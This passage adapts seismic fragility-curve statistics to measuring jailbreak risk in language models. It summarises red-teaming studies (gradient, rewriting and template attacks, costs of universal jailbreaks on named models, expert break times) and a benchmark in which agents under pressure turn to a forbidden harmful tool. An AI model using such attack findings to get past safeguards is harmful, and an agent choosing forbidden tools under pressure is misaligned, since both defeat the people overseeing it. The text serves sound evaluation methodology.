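Suppose a model fails 16 percent of the time under mild pressure, 50 percent under moderate pressure and 84 percent under severe pressure. If the evaluator numbers these levels 1, 2 and 4, the lognormal formula fits exactly, with a median of 2 and a dispersion of 0.69. If she numbers them 1, 10 and 100, the fit is also exact, but the median is 10 and the dispersion is 2.30. Because both values depend on how she numbers the levels, she shouldn't fit a curve through them. She can report the failure rate at each named level instead, which is usually the only option for tests that put a model under graded social or goal pressure.

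### Size of the change and number of attempts

Research on image classifiers has a measure of attack strength that comes close to the engineering ideal. The attacker adds a small change δ to an image and must keep its size, ‖δ‖, at or below a limit ε. The size is a norm, such as the largest change to any one pixel or the square root of the sum of all squared changes. An image's capacity is the smallest ε at which some permitted change makes the classifier fail. The share of images with a capacity of ε or less, plotted against ε, is a fragility curve. It can't fall as ε grows, because a larger limit permits every change that a smaller one does.

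Even for images, the norm alone isn't enough to measure attack strength. Random noise usually does much less damage than a calculated change of the same size, so the curve applies to a stated kind of attacker, most often the worst case.

Text has no comparable norm, because adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while a complete paraphrase can preserve it. One attack that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested appends 20 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) and then searches for better ones without changing their number. The attack's success rate rises between the first step and the tenth, but its strength as measured by the amount of added text stays the same.

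Attempts are easy to count on any model that evaluators can query, and the count is a ratio scale. But attempts by different methods take different amounts of work. In the same tests, each step of the 20-token attack tries 128 candidate inputs on the model before it produces one answer for the judge, while a step of an attack with ready-made templates produces only the answer. A count of attempts is therefore most useful within one method, where each attempt takes roughly the same effort. Even there, part of the rise in the curve is due to repetition, since a model with a constant failure rate per attempt is more likely to fail at least once as the number of attempts grows.

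### Computing effort

*Risk Under Pressure*, the June 2026 study by Ehghaghi and colleagues, puts different attacks on one scale by adding up their floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. A model with N parameters needs about 2NL operations to process L tokens, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 trillion for an answer of 250 tokens. The total for an attack includes the operations used to run the target model, run any second model that writes the prompts, calculate gradients and run the judge that checks each answer.

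The researchers chose operations because the count doesn't depend on the graphics card or the software. Conversion factors turn the count into energy, time and money. They acknowledge that it leaves out practical limits such as memory, delays and how much of the work can run in parallel. Calculating it also requires knowing the target model's size, which companies often keep secret for closed models. All ten models in the study are open.

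The study uses three attacks. A gradient attack (GCG) uses the target model's internal calculations to search for attack text. A rewriting attack (PAIR) has a second language model rephrase the request after each refusal. A template attack (JailBroken) inserts the request into ready-made prompts. The study ran each attack for up to ten steps on each of 200 HarmBench requests and repeated every test with ten random seeds.

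For a limit of λ steps, the study calculates two quantities:

- R(λ), the risk, is the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within λ steps.
- C(λ), the computational pressure, is the average number of operations spent per request by then. Spending on a request stops when the attack succeeds.

The risk-compute curve plots R against C. *Compute to 50 percent risk* is the smallest C(λ) at which R(λ) reaches 0.5. If the attack never reaches 0.5, the study records the value as infinite. Strictly, this is a censored observation, because the test shows only that the value exceeds the largest budget tried.

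This number resembles the median of a fragility curve but is usually lower. Suppose ten requests fall one at a time at steps 1 to 10, and each step uses one unit of resources per request. Half have fallen by step 5, so the median capacity is 5 units. At that point the attacker has used 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 units on the fallen requests and 5 units on each of the other five, an average of 4. At step 10 the average is only 5.5. Averaging compresses the upper part of the curve, so the median and dispersion are better calculated from the number of units at which each request fell.

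The second summary, *average efficiency*, is meant to show how much risk an attacker gains per operation. It is unrelated to the efficiency of an intensity measure. The study defines it as the area under the risk-compute curve divided by the largest C. This gives the curve's average height, a unitless number between 0 and 1. The published values, however, are in risk per trillion operations, which requires dividing by compute again. They are still useful for comparing attacks. On one version of the open model Tulu 3, neither the gradient attack nor the rewriting attack reached 50 percent risk, but the rewriting attack's average efficiency was seven times that of the gradient attack.

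The table gives the compute to 50 percent risk in trillions of operations, with the success rate after ten steps in parentheses.

| Model | Gradient attack | Rewriting attack | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before safety training | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | not reached (31%) | not reached (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, after preference training | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
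| Tulu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Qwen3 4B | not reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |
| Qwen3 8B, attacked with text optimized on Qwen2.5 0.5B | not reached (15%) | not tested | not tested |

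Tulu 3 was hardest to break after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The later training stages made it easier to break with all three attacks. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that preference training covered too few attacks and that the rewards in the last stage made careful refusals less common.

For the Qwen2.5 models, the compute the gradient attack needs to reach 50 percent risk rises 20-fold from the smallest model to the largest. Much of this increase comes from model size rather than better safeguards. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each step of the search takes up to 15 times as many operations, even if the attack succeeds in the same number of steps. The compute axis therefore depends on the model under test, just as spectral acceleration depends on the structure. For the template attack, which uses far less compute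 per step, the compute needed rises only 2.8-fold.

The absolute numbers also need careful interpretation. By the study's formula, a judge with 8 billion parameters should use 32 trillion operations per verdict if it reads 2,000 tokens, which is about the average length in the study. Several totals in the table are lower than that. An attacker who can tell at a glance whether an answer is useful doesn't need this computation at all.

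Computing effort alone isn't a sufficient measure of attack strength, because its effect depends on the attack method and the topic. On Qwen2.5 7B, the gradient attack needs about 18 times as many operations as the template attack to reach the same risk. For Qwen3 4B SafeRL under the template attack, reaching 50 percent risk takes about five times as much compute for harassment, the category that needs the most, as for cybercrime, which needs the least.

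Qwen3 4B SafeRL is a version of Qwen3 4B that its developers trained further to resist harmful requests. Whether it is safer than the original depends on the attack:

- Under the template attack it is slightly safer, with a compute to 50 percent risk of 24.5 trillion operations instead of 21.2.
- Under the rewriting attack the two curves cross. The original is safer at low budgets and the SafeRL version at high ones.
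- Under the gradient attack the SafeRL version is less safe at every budget. Its success rate after ten steps is 67 percent, compared with 36 percent for the original.

The researchers' explanation is that the safety training used ordinary-language prompts, while the gradient attack produces strings unlike anything in that training. Similarly, a building reinforced against fast shaking can remain weak against slow shaking.

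### Money

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, measures the cost of attacks in dollars. In July 2026 it tested whether four leading models would help with attacks in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Timm and colleagues require a universal jailbreak to score 75 percent, which means succeeding on 54 of the 72 requests in one of these domains.

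The researchers randomly assembled 1,000 attacks from 67 known building blocks and tested each one on 8 requests per domain. They tested attacks that worked on at least half of these on 24 more requests, and those that again worked on at least half on all 72. Breaking Grok 4.5 cost an average of $58 across 63 universal jailbreaks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, they found 18 universal jailbreaks at $278 each. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, for which the estimated lower bound on the cost is $14,200.

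An attacker needs only one success, and for this case Timm and colleagues have a second estimate:

cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V/W) × D

Here c is the average price of one attempt and s is the share of attacks that pass the 8-request screen. Each attack that passes is tried 103 times in total, enough to tell a success rate of 85 percent from one of 75 percent with reasonable confidence. V is the number of attacks in the pool, W is the number expected to pass both stages, and D is a correction that exceeds 1 when the successful attacks are near-copies of one another. If an attempt costs one cent, 5 percent of attacks pass the screen, 20 in 1,000 pass both stages and D is 2, the attacker can expect to pay $12.75.

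The two estimates can differ sharply. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's announcement, gives $24 as the price of breaking Grok 4.5 in cyber, its weakest domain. The second estimate for the same model and domain is $206, or $954 if the attacker skips the screen. Under the second estimate, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which the testers broke Grok 4.5, because near-copies and attacks that barely pass count for less. However, the order of the four models stayed the same under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried.

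When the researchers raise the success rate that a universal jailbreak must reach, the estimated cost falls, because the formula then calls for fewer confirming attempts. This conflicts with how fragility curves work, since a stricter limit state can never be easier to reach.

Dollars form a ratio scale, and a buyer or regulator will understand them at once. But the price per attempt depends on the number of tokens and the developer's rates. If a company doubles its rates, its model becomes twice as expensive to break even though its safeguards haven't changed.

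The attacker's skill matters even more. When an experienced tester put together 500 attacks by hand from the same building blocks, 77 percent were universal for Grok 4.5 and 46 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 6 and 2 percent of the random attacks. A skilled attacker therefore gets many more successes from the same budget, so a curve over dollars has to state the attacker's skill. The ten combinations of these two models and five domains still ranked in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between the success rates of random and expert attacks.

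The $14,200 figure is a censored observation. It follows from the rule that if none of n random attacks succeeds, the true success rate is probably below 3/n. The report gives the same bound for all twelve combinations of model and domain in which the testers found no universal jailbreak, including Grok 4.5 in biology. The figure therefore reflects the amount of testing more than the strength of any one model, and it is not an estimate of the price of breaking Claude Fable 5.

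FAR.AI also notes that the testers left out attacks that learn from the target's replies, which can be particularly effective against well-defended models, and did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. The prices assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, so the announcement describes them as a measure of how hard an attack is to find, not as market prices. It adds that a model is not certified secure just because the leaderboard shows no universal jailbreak for it.

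### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute used expert time to measure the 40-fold increase between model generations. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk for FAR.AI, gives more detailed times. The institute's team broke one model in about 10 minutes but needed more than seven hours to break another released six months later. Times also vary by topic and company. One model took about five hours to break for requests for help with biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours.

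Hours count the human work of inventing an attack, which operations and dollars miss, but Davies calls the measure "pretty rough". Its efficiency is unknown, because a single time for each model doesn't show how much that time would vary if another team tried, or if the same team tried other ideas. Evaluators would need many teams working independently to draw a curve, and few can afford that.

The measure also depends on what the testers already know. The 10-minute result came from a public attack that the team had used before. If someone published a working attack on the second model, the time needed to break it could fall from seven hours to minutes, even though the model had not changed. The UK AI Security Institute's methods also improved during its two years of testing, so comparing an early model with a late one may understate how much safeguards have progressed. Its *Frontier AI Trends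 Report* limits the 40-fold figure to certain categories of malicious request, so the figure does not describe a model's safeguards as a whole.

### The capability gap

Operations, dollars and hours measure the resources an attacker uses. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) instead measure the attacker's capability relative to the target's. They had language models attack other language models in more than 600 pairings, with 29 targets and four attack methods. They first removed the attackers' safety training so that the attackers would not refuse the task. For each pair, they recorded the success rate of the best method on 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 attempts per request.

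Their measure of capability is the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. If a is the attacker's score and t the target's, both as fractions, the capability gap is

δ = ln( a/(1 − a) ) − ln( t/(1 − t) ).

The gap is zero when the scores are equal and negative when the target is more capable. The success rate follows an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(kδ + b)).

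The typical target has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. By this formula an attacker succeeds on 31 percent of requests against an equally capable target, on 72 percent if the gap is 1, and on 7 percent if it is −1.

The lognormal formula requires positive intensities, so it can't use δ, which can be negative. But δ is the logarithm of a ratio that is always positive, the attacker's odds of a correct answer divided by the target's. Plotted against this ratio, the sigmoid closely resembles a lognormal fragility curve, with a median of 1.6 and a dispersion of about 1.05. An attacker therefore needs odds about 60 percent better than the target's to succeed on half of the requests.

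Panfilov and colleagues use the curve to forecast how well human attackers will do. They assume that a human tester scores 89.8 percent. The formula predicts that this tester will succeed on 31 percent of requests against a model with the same score, and on 11 percent against a model that scores 95 percent. They also assume that an exam score measures a human's strength as an attacker as well as it measures a language model's.

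Within the study, the capability gap predicts attack success well. When four unusually robust targets are excluded, capability explains 83 percent of the variation across targets in the highest success rate any attacker achieved. A curve fitted to Qwen2.5 targets also came close to the results for closed models from Google and OpenAI that were not used in the fit.

The gap alone isn't a sufficient measure of attack strength. The four exceptions, all early Llama models, resisted far more capable attackers than their scores would suggest, probably because their developers trained them heavily to refuse. Stronger attack methods also moved the curve to the left and made it steeper. The attackers' scores in social science subjects such as psychology predicted their success better than those in science and engineering, so an exam that tests skills closer to persuasion might be a more efficient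 measure.

The capability gap fits the institute's data less well. In a competition where people attacked many models, capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness. Davies attributes the large improvements to targeted work by companies, such as separate classifiers that watch for harmful exchanges. A capability gap can't explain why the model held out for five hours on biology but 10 minutes on other topics, because its capability was the same in both cases. The sigmoid probably describes language models attacking targets with ordinary safety training, and is a poor guide to systems with extra layers of defense.

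### When one number is not enough

When one number leaves out too much about an earthquake, engineers can describe it with two or three. Jalayer, Beck and Zareian, in *Analyzing the Sufficiency of Alternative Scalar and Vector Intensity Measures*, use information theory to compare the sufficiency of such descriptions. Evaluators can apply the same idea to attacks. Suppose testers use two attack methods equally often, and at a certain cost one succeeds 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, so that half of all attacks succeed. Without knowing the method, the uncertainty about the outcome is 1 bit, as for a coin toss. Knowing the method reduces it to 0.47 bits. Cost alone therefore misses about half of the information, and a single curve over cost would mostly reflect the testers' mix of methods.

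When the missing factor is a category, such as the method of attack or the topic, the simplest remedy is to plot a separate curve for each category. Within one method, the evaluator can use the number of attempts as the axis and doesn't need a unit that works across methods. She can still plot the curves on a shared cost axis afterwards to see which method costs least at each level of risk.

This changes the comparison between Qwen3 4B and its SafeRL version. On both models, the template attack takes the least effort to reach 50 percent risk, and safety training raised that effort by only 16 percent. However, the most successful attack on the original succeeded on 98 percent of requests within ten steps, while no attack succeeded on more than 83 percent against the SafeRL version. An attacker who can choose any method would therefore find the SafeRL version somewhat harder to break, despite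 its weakness against the gradient attack. Attackers could also combine methods or invent new ones, so the highest measured curve is only a lower limit on the risk.

When the missing factor is itself a number, the evaluator can fit a surface. With x attempts and a capability gap of δ, for instance, she could use

P(failure | x, δ) = Φ( A + B ln x + Gδ ).

For a fixed gap, this surface reduces to an ordinary lognormal fragility curve with dispersion 1/B. If A = −1, B = 0.6 and G = 0.9, the median is about 5 attempts for an attacker as capable as the target and about 24 for one with a gap of −1. The formula assumes that the gap moves the curve without changing its steepness. If a stronger attacker also makes the curve steeper, the evaluator has to add a term that multiplies δ by ln x.

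A surface needs many more tests than a curve. With 200 responses at each point, six levels of one measure take 1,200 responses, and all 36 combinations of six levels of two measures take 7,200. A judge has to score every response. It makes sense for most evaluators to begin with one curve for each method of attack, and to add a second axis only if the curves for different attackers or conditions still lie far apart.

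## Choosing test levels and numbers of trials

After choosing a criterion and an axis, the evaluator has to decide which intensities to test and how many trials to run at each. The choice matters most when each trial takes a lot of work, for example when people have to read every response. Earthquake engineers face the same problem with slow simulations, and two of their test plans also apply to AI systems.

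### Two ways to collect failures

The ten capacities of the six-story building came from incremental dynamic analysis (Vamvatsikos and Cornell, 2002), which gives one capacity per ground motion. In multiple stripes analysis, the engineer instead fixes a few intensities in advance and tests the building at each one with a different set of motions. This gives a count of failures at each intensity, for instance 3 of 40 at 0.5 g and 21 of 40 at 1 g, but no capacity for any single motion. The share of failures can fall as intensity rises, because each intensity has different motions.

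AI testers can apply the incremental design by raising the intensity on each prompt until the model fails, as Ehghaghi and colleagues do with attack steps. The design suits any measure of intensity that accumulates during a run, such as attempts or spending, because one run to the largest budget also gives the result for every smaller budget.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) raises the pressure on AI agents in a similar way. The agent has a safe tool and a forbidden, harmful one. Either is supposed to complete its task, but the safe tool always returns an error. The agent then receives up to twelve increasingly urgent messages, which stop if it uses the harmful tool. If it never uses the harmful tool, the observation is censored.

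In the engineers' procedure, a simulated building is undamaged at the start of every run, but an agent that reaches the twelfth message has already read the first eleven. Its capacity therefore reflects the whole sequence, and the same agent might react differently if the twelfth message came first. An evaluator who wants to measure the effect of each level alone has to start a new conversation for each message.

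Random sampling also makes a model look weaker in incremental tests with smaller steps, because more steps give it more chances to fail. If a model has a 1 percent chance of failing at every level, a test with 12 steps will record a failure on 11 percent of prompts, and a test with 60 steps will record one on 45 percent.

The counterpart of multiple stripes analysis is to test fresh prompts at each fixed level. It suits axes that don't accumulate, such as the size of a change to the input. *Beyond the greenwash* (Northen and Wang, 2026) uses fixed levels to test whether models make decisions that irreversibly harm living systems. It has six pressure levels, from a neutral request to maximal pressure, but reuses the same 40 scenarios at every level. Only 22 of the scenarios count toward the failure rate, so one changed answer moves the rate by 4.5 percentage points.

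### Which design needs fewer tests

Baker compared the two designs with simulated data, so that he knew the right answer in advance. The procedure has four steps:

1. Assume a true fragility curve, here with a median (θ) of 1 and a dispersion (β) of 0.4.
2. Generate random failures and survivals from that curve, as if they came from structural tests.
3. Fit a new curve to these results without using the true values.
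4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 1,000 times and see how widely the fitted curves vary.

For the incremental design he used 20 motions and raised the intensity of each in steps of 0.1 until it caused collapse, which took 227 analyses on average. The largest stripes design used 45 motions at each of three intensities, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, or 135 analyses. The table gives the scatter of the estimates, meaning their standard deviation as a percentage of their mean. The last three rows are for the yearly rate of collapse at sites with different hazard curves. In the two idealized curves, the frequency of shaking is inversely proportional to the square or the cube of its intensity.

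| | Incremental, 20 motions | Incremental, stopped when half have failed | Stripes, 3 levels × 45 | Stripes, 3 levels × 30 | Stripes, 2 levels × 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses | 227 | 184 | 135 | 90 | 90 |
| Median (θ) | 9% | 10% | 6% | 8% | 7% |
| Dispersion (β) | 16% | 26% | 20% | 26% | 40% |
| Yearly rate, Los Angeles | 29% | 65% | 20% | 27% | 33% |
| Yearly rate, square law | 22% | 39% | 15% | 20% | 24% |
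| Yearly rate, cube law | 38% | 57% | 33% | 55% | 51% |

In Baker's table, the stripes design with 135 analyses does best on four of the five measures, though he writes that it does best on all five. The full incremental design estimates the dispersion more precisely, with a scatter of 16 percent compared with 20 percent for the stripes design.

The incremental design estimates dispersion well because it locates each capacity to within 0.1, while a test in a stripe shows only whether the capacity lies above or below the chosen level. But about 100 of its 227 analyses are at intensities of 0.5 or less, where the assumed building almost never collapses. The precision depends on the number of motions. With 20 capacities and a dispersion of 0.4, the scatter in the median is 0.4/√20, or 9 percent, however many analyses it took to find the capacities.

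A faster search would change the comparison. Suppose the engineer considers 31 intensities from 0.1 to 3.1. For each motion, she tests the middle intensity first, then repeatedly tests the middle of the remaining upper or lower half, depending on the result. She needs five analyses per motion, or 100 in total, for nearly the same precision as with 227. Compared with the stripes design of 90 analyses at three levels, this search would estimate the dispersion much better and the median slightly worse. Baker notes that efficient searches have existed since 2002, but that many engineers still use fixed steps because they are simpler.

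The halving search is less reliable for language models. It assumes that a prompt which fails at one level would fail at every higher level, so a single chance refusal can send the search to the wrong half of the range. An evaluator can repeat each test several times, but that loses much of the saving in tests.

### Where to put the levels

Baker also varied the positions of the stripes, with 40 motions at each of three levels and the middle level halfway between the other two. He discarded any set of levels whose estimates were off by more than 10 percent on average. The best positions for the rest depend on what the engineer wants to know:

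- For the median, the outer levels should be where about 20 and 70 percent of tests fail.
- For the dispersion, they should be farther apart, at about 20 and 96 percent.
- For the yearly rate of collapse, they should be at about 2 and 40 percent.

The last pair is lower because weak shaking is much more common than strong shaking. Under the square law, shaking above a given intensity is four times as frequent as shaking above twice that intensity, so a small error in the lower tail of the fragility curve can matter more than a large one near the top. With only two levels, the best positions for estimating the yearly rate move up to about 10 and 70 percent. If the lower of two levels produces no failures, the results can't determine a curve, but with three levels, one without failures is still informative.

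Statisticians who plan drug and toxicity tests have a different general rule for choosing test levels. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) explains that, for an S-shaped dose-response curve, the most informative design puts half of the tests on each "shoulder", where a small change in dose still changes the response rate. In one example, the two doses are about 148 and 302 micromoles per liter. This design is meant to estimate both parameters of the curve well, and it gives no extra weight to the low doses that people encounter most often.

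Safety evaluators who want to estimate harm in ordinary use should follow Baker's placement for the yearly rate and run most of their trials in the lower tail. (Attackers can choose how hard to push, which changes the weighting, as a later section explains.) Failures in the lower tail are rare, so evaluators need many trials to observe them. At a true failure rate of 2 percent, 40 trials have a 45 percent chance of producing no failures. A 95 percent chance of seeing at least one requires 149 trials, or about 3,000 if the true rate is 0.1 percent.

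Test levels that seem evenly spaced to their designer can miss the part of the curve where a model's behavior changes most. *RefusalBench* (2025) tests whether models decline to answer questions with built-in flaws of low, medium or high intensity. Across models, the refusal rate rises by an average of 47 percentage points from low to medium, but without a level in between, readers can't tell whether the rise is sudden or gradual. On one of its two question sets, GPT-4o's refusal rate rises by only 1 point from medium to high, so the high level adds almost no information about that model. The same level can also fall on different parts of different models' curves. On the other question set, GPT-4o refuses 63 percent of the low-intensity questions, while o4-mini refuses 18 percent.

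### A budget of 600 trials

The best test levels depend on the curve, which the evaluator doesn't know before testing. Baker recommends starting with a rough guess, running a first set of tests and using the results to choose the next level. The following example uses invented numbers to show how this might work for an AI system.

An evaluator wants to know how often a model complies with harmful requests at the end of a long conversation. The intensity is the length of the conversation in thousands of tokens. She can run at most 600 trials. Each uses a new base prompt, and a person checks the response. Most real conversations are short, so she cares most about the lower tail of the curve. From tests of an earlier model, she guesses a median of 80 and a dispersion of 0.8.

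She spends 120 trials on a pilot and spreads them over four levels in case the guess is wrong.

| Conversation length (thousand tokens) | Trials | Failures expected from the guess | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 20 | 30 | 1.2 | 8 |
| 40 | 30 | 5.8 | 18 |
| 80 | 30 | 15 | 26 |

The model is much weaker than she guessed. A curve fitted to the pilot has a median of about 33 and a dispersion of 0.8, which gives failure rates of about 2 percent at a length of 6, 18 percent at 16 and 40 percent at 27. She puts 300 of the remaining 480 trials at 6 and 90 at each of the other two lengths. She should expect only about 5 failures among the 300, and an automated judge's false alarms could easily outnumber them, so a person checks every response.

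Without the pilot, she would have applied the same rule to her guess and run 200 trials at each of 15, 40 and 65. If the pilot's curve is correct, the standard error of the median would then have been about 5 percent instead of 7. For conversations of 5,000 tokens, where the true failure rate is 0.9 percent, the extra work of the pilot only reduced the standard error from 0.5 percentage points to 0.4.

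The pilot helps much more if the lognormal formula is wrong. Suppose the model fails 4 percent of the time at a length of 6, perhaps because a few prompts cause failures in conversations of any length. The second round will then produce about 12 failures at that length instead of 5, and the evaluator will probably notice that the curve doesn't fit. The plan without a pilot has no trials below 15, so its estimate for short conversations would depend entirely on the formula.

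### Choosing every test from the results so far

An evaluator can also update her plan after every test. Van Biesbroeck and colleagues begin with two tests and then repeatedly choose the intensity whose result should change their estimate of the curve the most. A test whose outcome is nearly certain would change the estimate little, so the chosen intensities fall into two groups, one on each side of the median.

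They tried the method on a computer model of a pipe system from a French nuclear reactor, with 80,000 artificial earthquakes to choose from. Only about one in ten made the pipe fail. With 20 earthquakes picked at random, the estimated curve was often a vertical step with a misleadingly narrow margin of error, because too few tests ended in failure. With 20 chosen by the method, the estimate followed the true curve. An evaluator who samples prompts from ordinary use has the same problem as an engineer who picks earthquakes at random, since nearly all of her trials will end in safe responses.

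Van Biesbroeck and colleagues suggest stopping when another test changes the estimated curve by less than about 5 percent. A second rule, based on how much information each test adds, stopped after about 60 tests with spectral acceleration as the intensity measure and 40 with peak ground acceleration.

Other methods don't assume a lognormal curve. *Efficient Seismic fragility curve estimation by Active Learning on Support Vector Machines* (Sainct, Feau and colleagues, 2018) trains a classifier to separate failures from survivals and runs the next simulation on an earthquake close to the boundary, where the classifier is least certain.

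### Reusing prompts

Giving each of the 600 trials above its own base prompt would take more than twice as many prompts as the MLCommons benchmark contains, so most evaluators will want to reuse the same prompts at every level. Differences between levels then can't come from differences between prompts. But the results at different levels are no longer independent, because a prompt that is unusually easy to break will probably raise the failure rate at several of them.

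Baker reports that this dependence usually makes little difference to the estimated median and dispersion. It matters more for the margin of error. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), a study of GPT-4-series models, tests 25 variations of each base prompt and treats the results for one prompt as a cluster. If the responses within a cluster have a correlation of ρ, then n responses in clusters of m are worth only about

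n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 40 base prompts, 25 variations of each and a correlation of 0.3, 1,000 responses carry as much information as about 122 independent ones. More variations hardly help, so the evaluator should spend her budget on new base prompts.

The same study includes only base prompts that the model refused in their original form. That is reasonable for studying how refusals break down, but it forces the failure rate to be zero at zero intensity. A fragility curve drawn from such prompts would leave out every request that the model answers without an attack.

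### Extremes that never occur

Engineers have few recordings of very strong earthquakes, so they scale up recordings of weaker ones. *Bias assessment in Incremental Dynamic Analysis due to record scaling* (2014) notes that critics object to the unrealistic multipliers this often requires. A recording of a weak earthquake multiplied by five can differ from a recording of a strong one in its frequencies and duration.

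Baker (2007), in *Measuring Bias in Structural Response Caused by Ground Motion Scaling*, tested whether this matters for a seven-story concrete building in Los Angeles. He scaled 40 recordings to each of six intensities and checked whether those with larger multipliers bent the building more. When he picked the recordings arbitrarily, they did at nearly every intensity. Real shaking of rare strength tends to have a peak near one frequency, while an ordinary recording scaled up to match that peak is too strong at other frequencies. When he chose recordings with the right balance of frequencies, he found no significant trend at any intensity.

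Incremental dynamic analysis is more prone to this problem because it uses the same motions from the weakest level to the strongest. In *Introducing Adaptive Incremental Dynamic Analysis*, Lin and Baker (2013) propose a compromise that gradually replaces the motions as the intensity rises. For a 20-story building tested at seven intensities, their method needed 76 motions and stripe analysis needed 280. The two methods gave similar results, while an incremental analysis with nearly the same motions throughout overestimated the building's response.

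The evaluator with the long conversations could make the same mistake. If she pads a short conversation with filler until it reaches 80,000 tokens, she will measure how the model handles filler. Real conversations of that length have a history of requests, corrections and changes of topic. She can adapt Baker's check by testing conversations of equal length with different amounts of padding. If the failure rate depends on the amount of padding, she needs real or at least realistic long conversations at the upper levels.

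### Levels chosen after the results

Using a pilot to choose the levels for a second round does little harm, provided the evaluator keeps all the results and fits the curve to both rounds. But it complicates the margin of error. Gauchy, Feau and Garnier (2021), in *Importance sampling based active learning for parametric seismic fragility curve estimation*, point out that the tests are no longer independent, so engineers can't use the ordinary bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. Their method weights each result to correct for the choice of levels. If it tests an intensity three times as often as random sampling would, each result at that intensity counts a third as much. They also draw a fixed share of tests from the original distribution, so that no single result can receive a very large weight.

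Selective reporting causes a larger error. Suppose a model fails 5 percent of the time at all six levels of a test, with 40 new prompts at each. An evaluator who defines the breaking point as the first level with an observed failure rate of 10 percent or more will find one 59 percent of the time. Adding trials only at levels with surprising results, or dropping a level because its rate seems too low, distorts the curve similarly.

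*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026), a study of language models whose training goes wrong, gives an example of choosing a test level by a rule set in advance. The researchers needed a disturbance that did visible damage, so they first set a criterion that the model's prediction error had to rise by at least 0.30, starting no sooner than 50 training steps after the disturbance. They then tried four strengths on a single training run. The first three raised the error by 0.05, 0.06 and 0.11, and the fourth raised it by 0.44. They repeated the fourth, unchanged, on two new runs, and the error rose by 0.45 and 0.43. A safety evaluator can likewise set the rule for choosing levels before the pilot and confirm any apparent breaking point on prompts that weren't used to find it.

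## Fitting the curve and stating its uncertainty

After a test, the evaluator knows how many trials she ran at each intensity and how many ended in failure. She fits a fragility curve to these counts by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the median (θ) and dispersion (β) that make the observed counts most probable.

### Maximum likelihood

If a curve gives a failure probability p at some intensity, and the n trials there are independent, the probability of exactly z failures is

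C(n, z) · p^z · (1 − p)^(n − z),

where C(n, z) is the number of ways to choose which z trials fail. Multiplying these probabilities across all levels gives the likelihood of the curve. In practice, software maximizes its logarithm,

ln L(θ, β) = Σ [ z ln p + (n − z) ln(1 − p) ] + constant, with p = Φ( ln(x/θ) / β ),

where the sum runs over the levels.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the evaluator runs 100 trials at each of three attack strengths, 1, 2 and 4, and finds 2, 16 and 50 failures. A candidate curve with θ = 4 and β = 0.4 gives a failure probability of 0.03 percent at strength 1, so the chance of exactly two failures in 100 trials is about 1 in 3,000. With β = 0.68, the failure probability at strength 1 is about 2 percent, and the chance of exactly two failures is 27 percent. The software compares candidates by how probable they make the results at all three strengths together.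 The best curve has θ = 3.99 and β = 0.68.

Most statistical packages can do this calculation as probit regression on ln x. They fit

p = Φ(a + b ln x),

which is the lognormal formula with b = 1/β and a = −ln(θ)/β. For the example, the package returns a = −2.026 and b = 1.465, so β = 1/b = 0.68 and θ = e^(−a/b) = 3.99. Baker points out that the method also works with a single trial at each intensity. An evaluator who tests long conversations can therefore enter the exact length of each one instead of rounding it to a few levels.

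Least squares, which picks the curve with the smallest total squared distance from the observed failure rates, is the wrong method here because the rates aren't equally precise. With 100 trials, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points at a failure rate of 2 percent and 5 points at 50 percent, but least squares treats a 3-point miss the same at both. Baker compares predicting 10 percent where no tests failed with predicting 60 percent where half failed. Both predictions miss by 10 points, but with 40 tests at each level, a true rate of 10 percent would produce no failures only 1.5 percent of the time, while a true rate of 60 percent would produce 20 or fewer about 13 percent of the time. In Baker's example, least squares gave higher failure probabilities at low intensities than the data supported.

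### The lower tail depends on the assumed shape

The invented data determine the middle of the curve fairly well. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 3.4 to 4.7 for the median and 0.54 to 0.92 for the dispersion. To see how much the tail depends on the lognormal formula, the evaluator can fit a logistic curve to the same counts:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b ln x)).

| Attack strength | Failures | 95% interval for the rate | Lognormal fit | Logistic fit |
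|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | not tested | | 0.0025% | 0.08% |
| 0.5 | not tested | | 0.12% | 0.46% |
| 1 | 2 of 100 | 0.6–7.0% | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 16 of 100 | 10.1–24.4% | 15.6% | 14.5% |
| 4 | 50 of 100 | 40.4–59.6% | 50.2% | 50.7% |
| 8 | not tested | | 85% | 86% |

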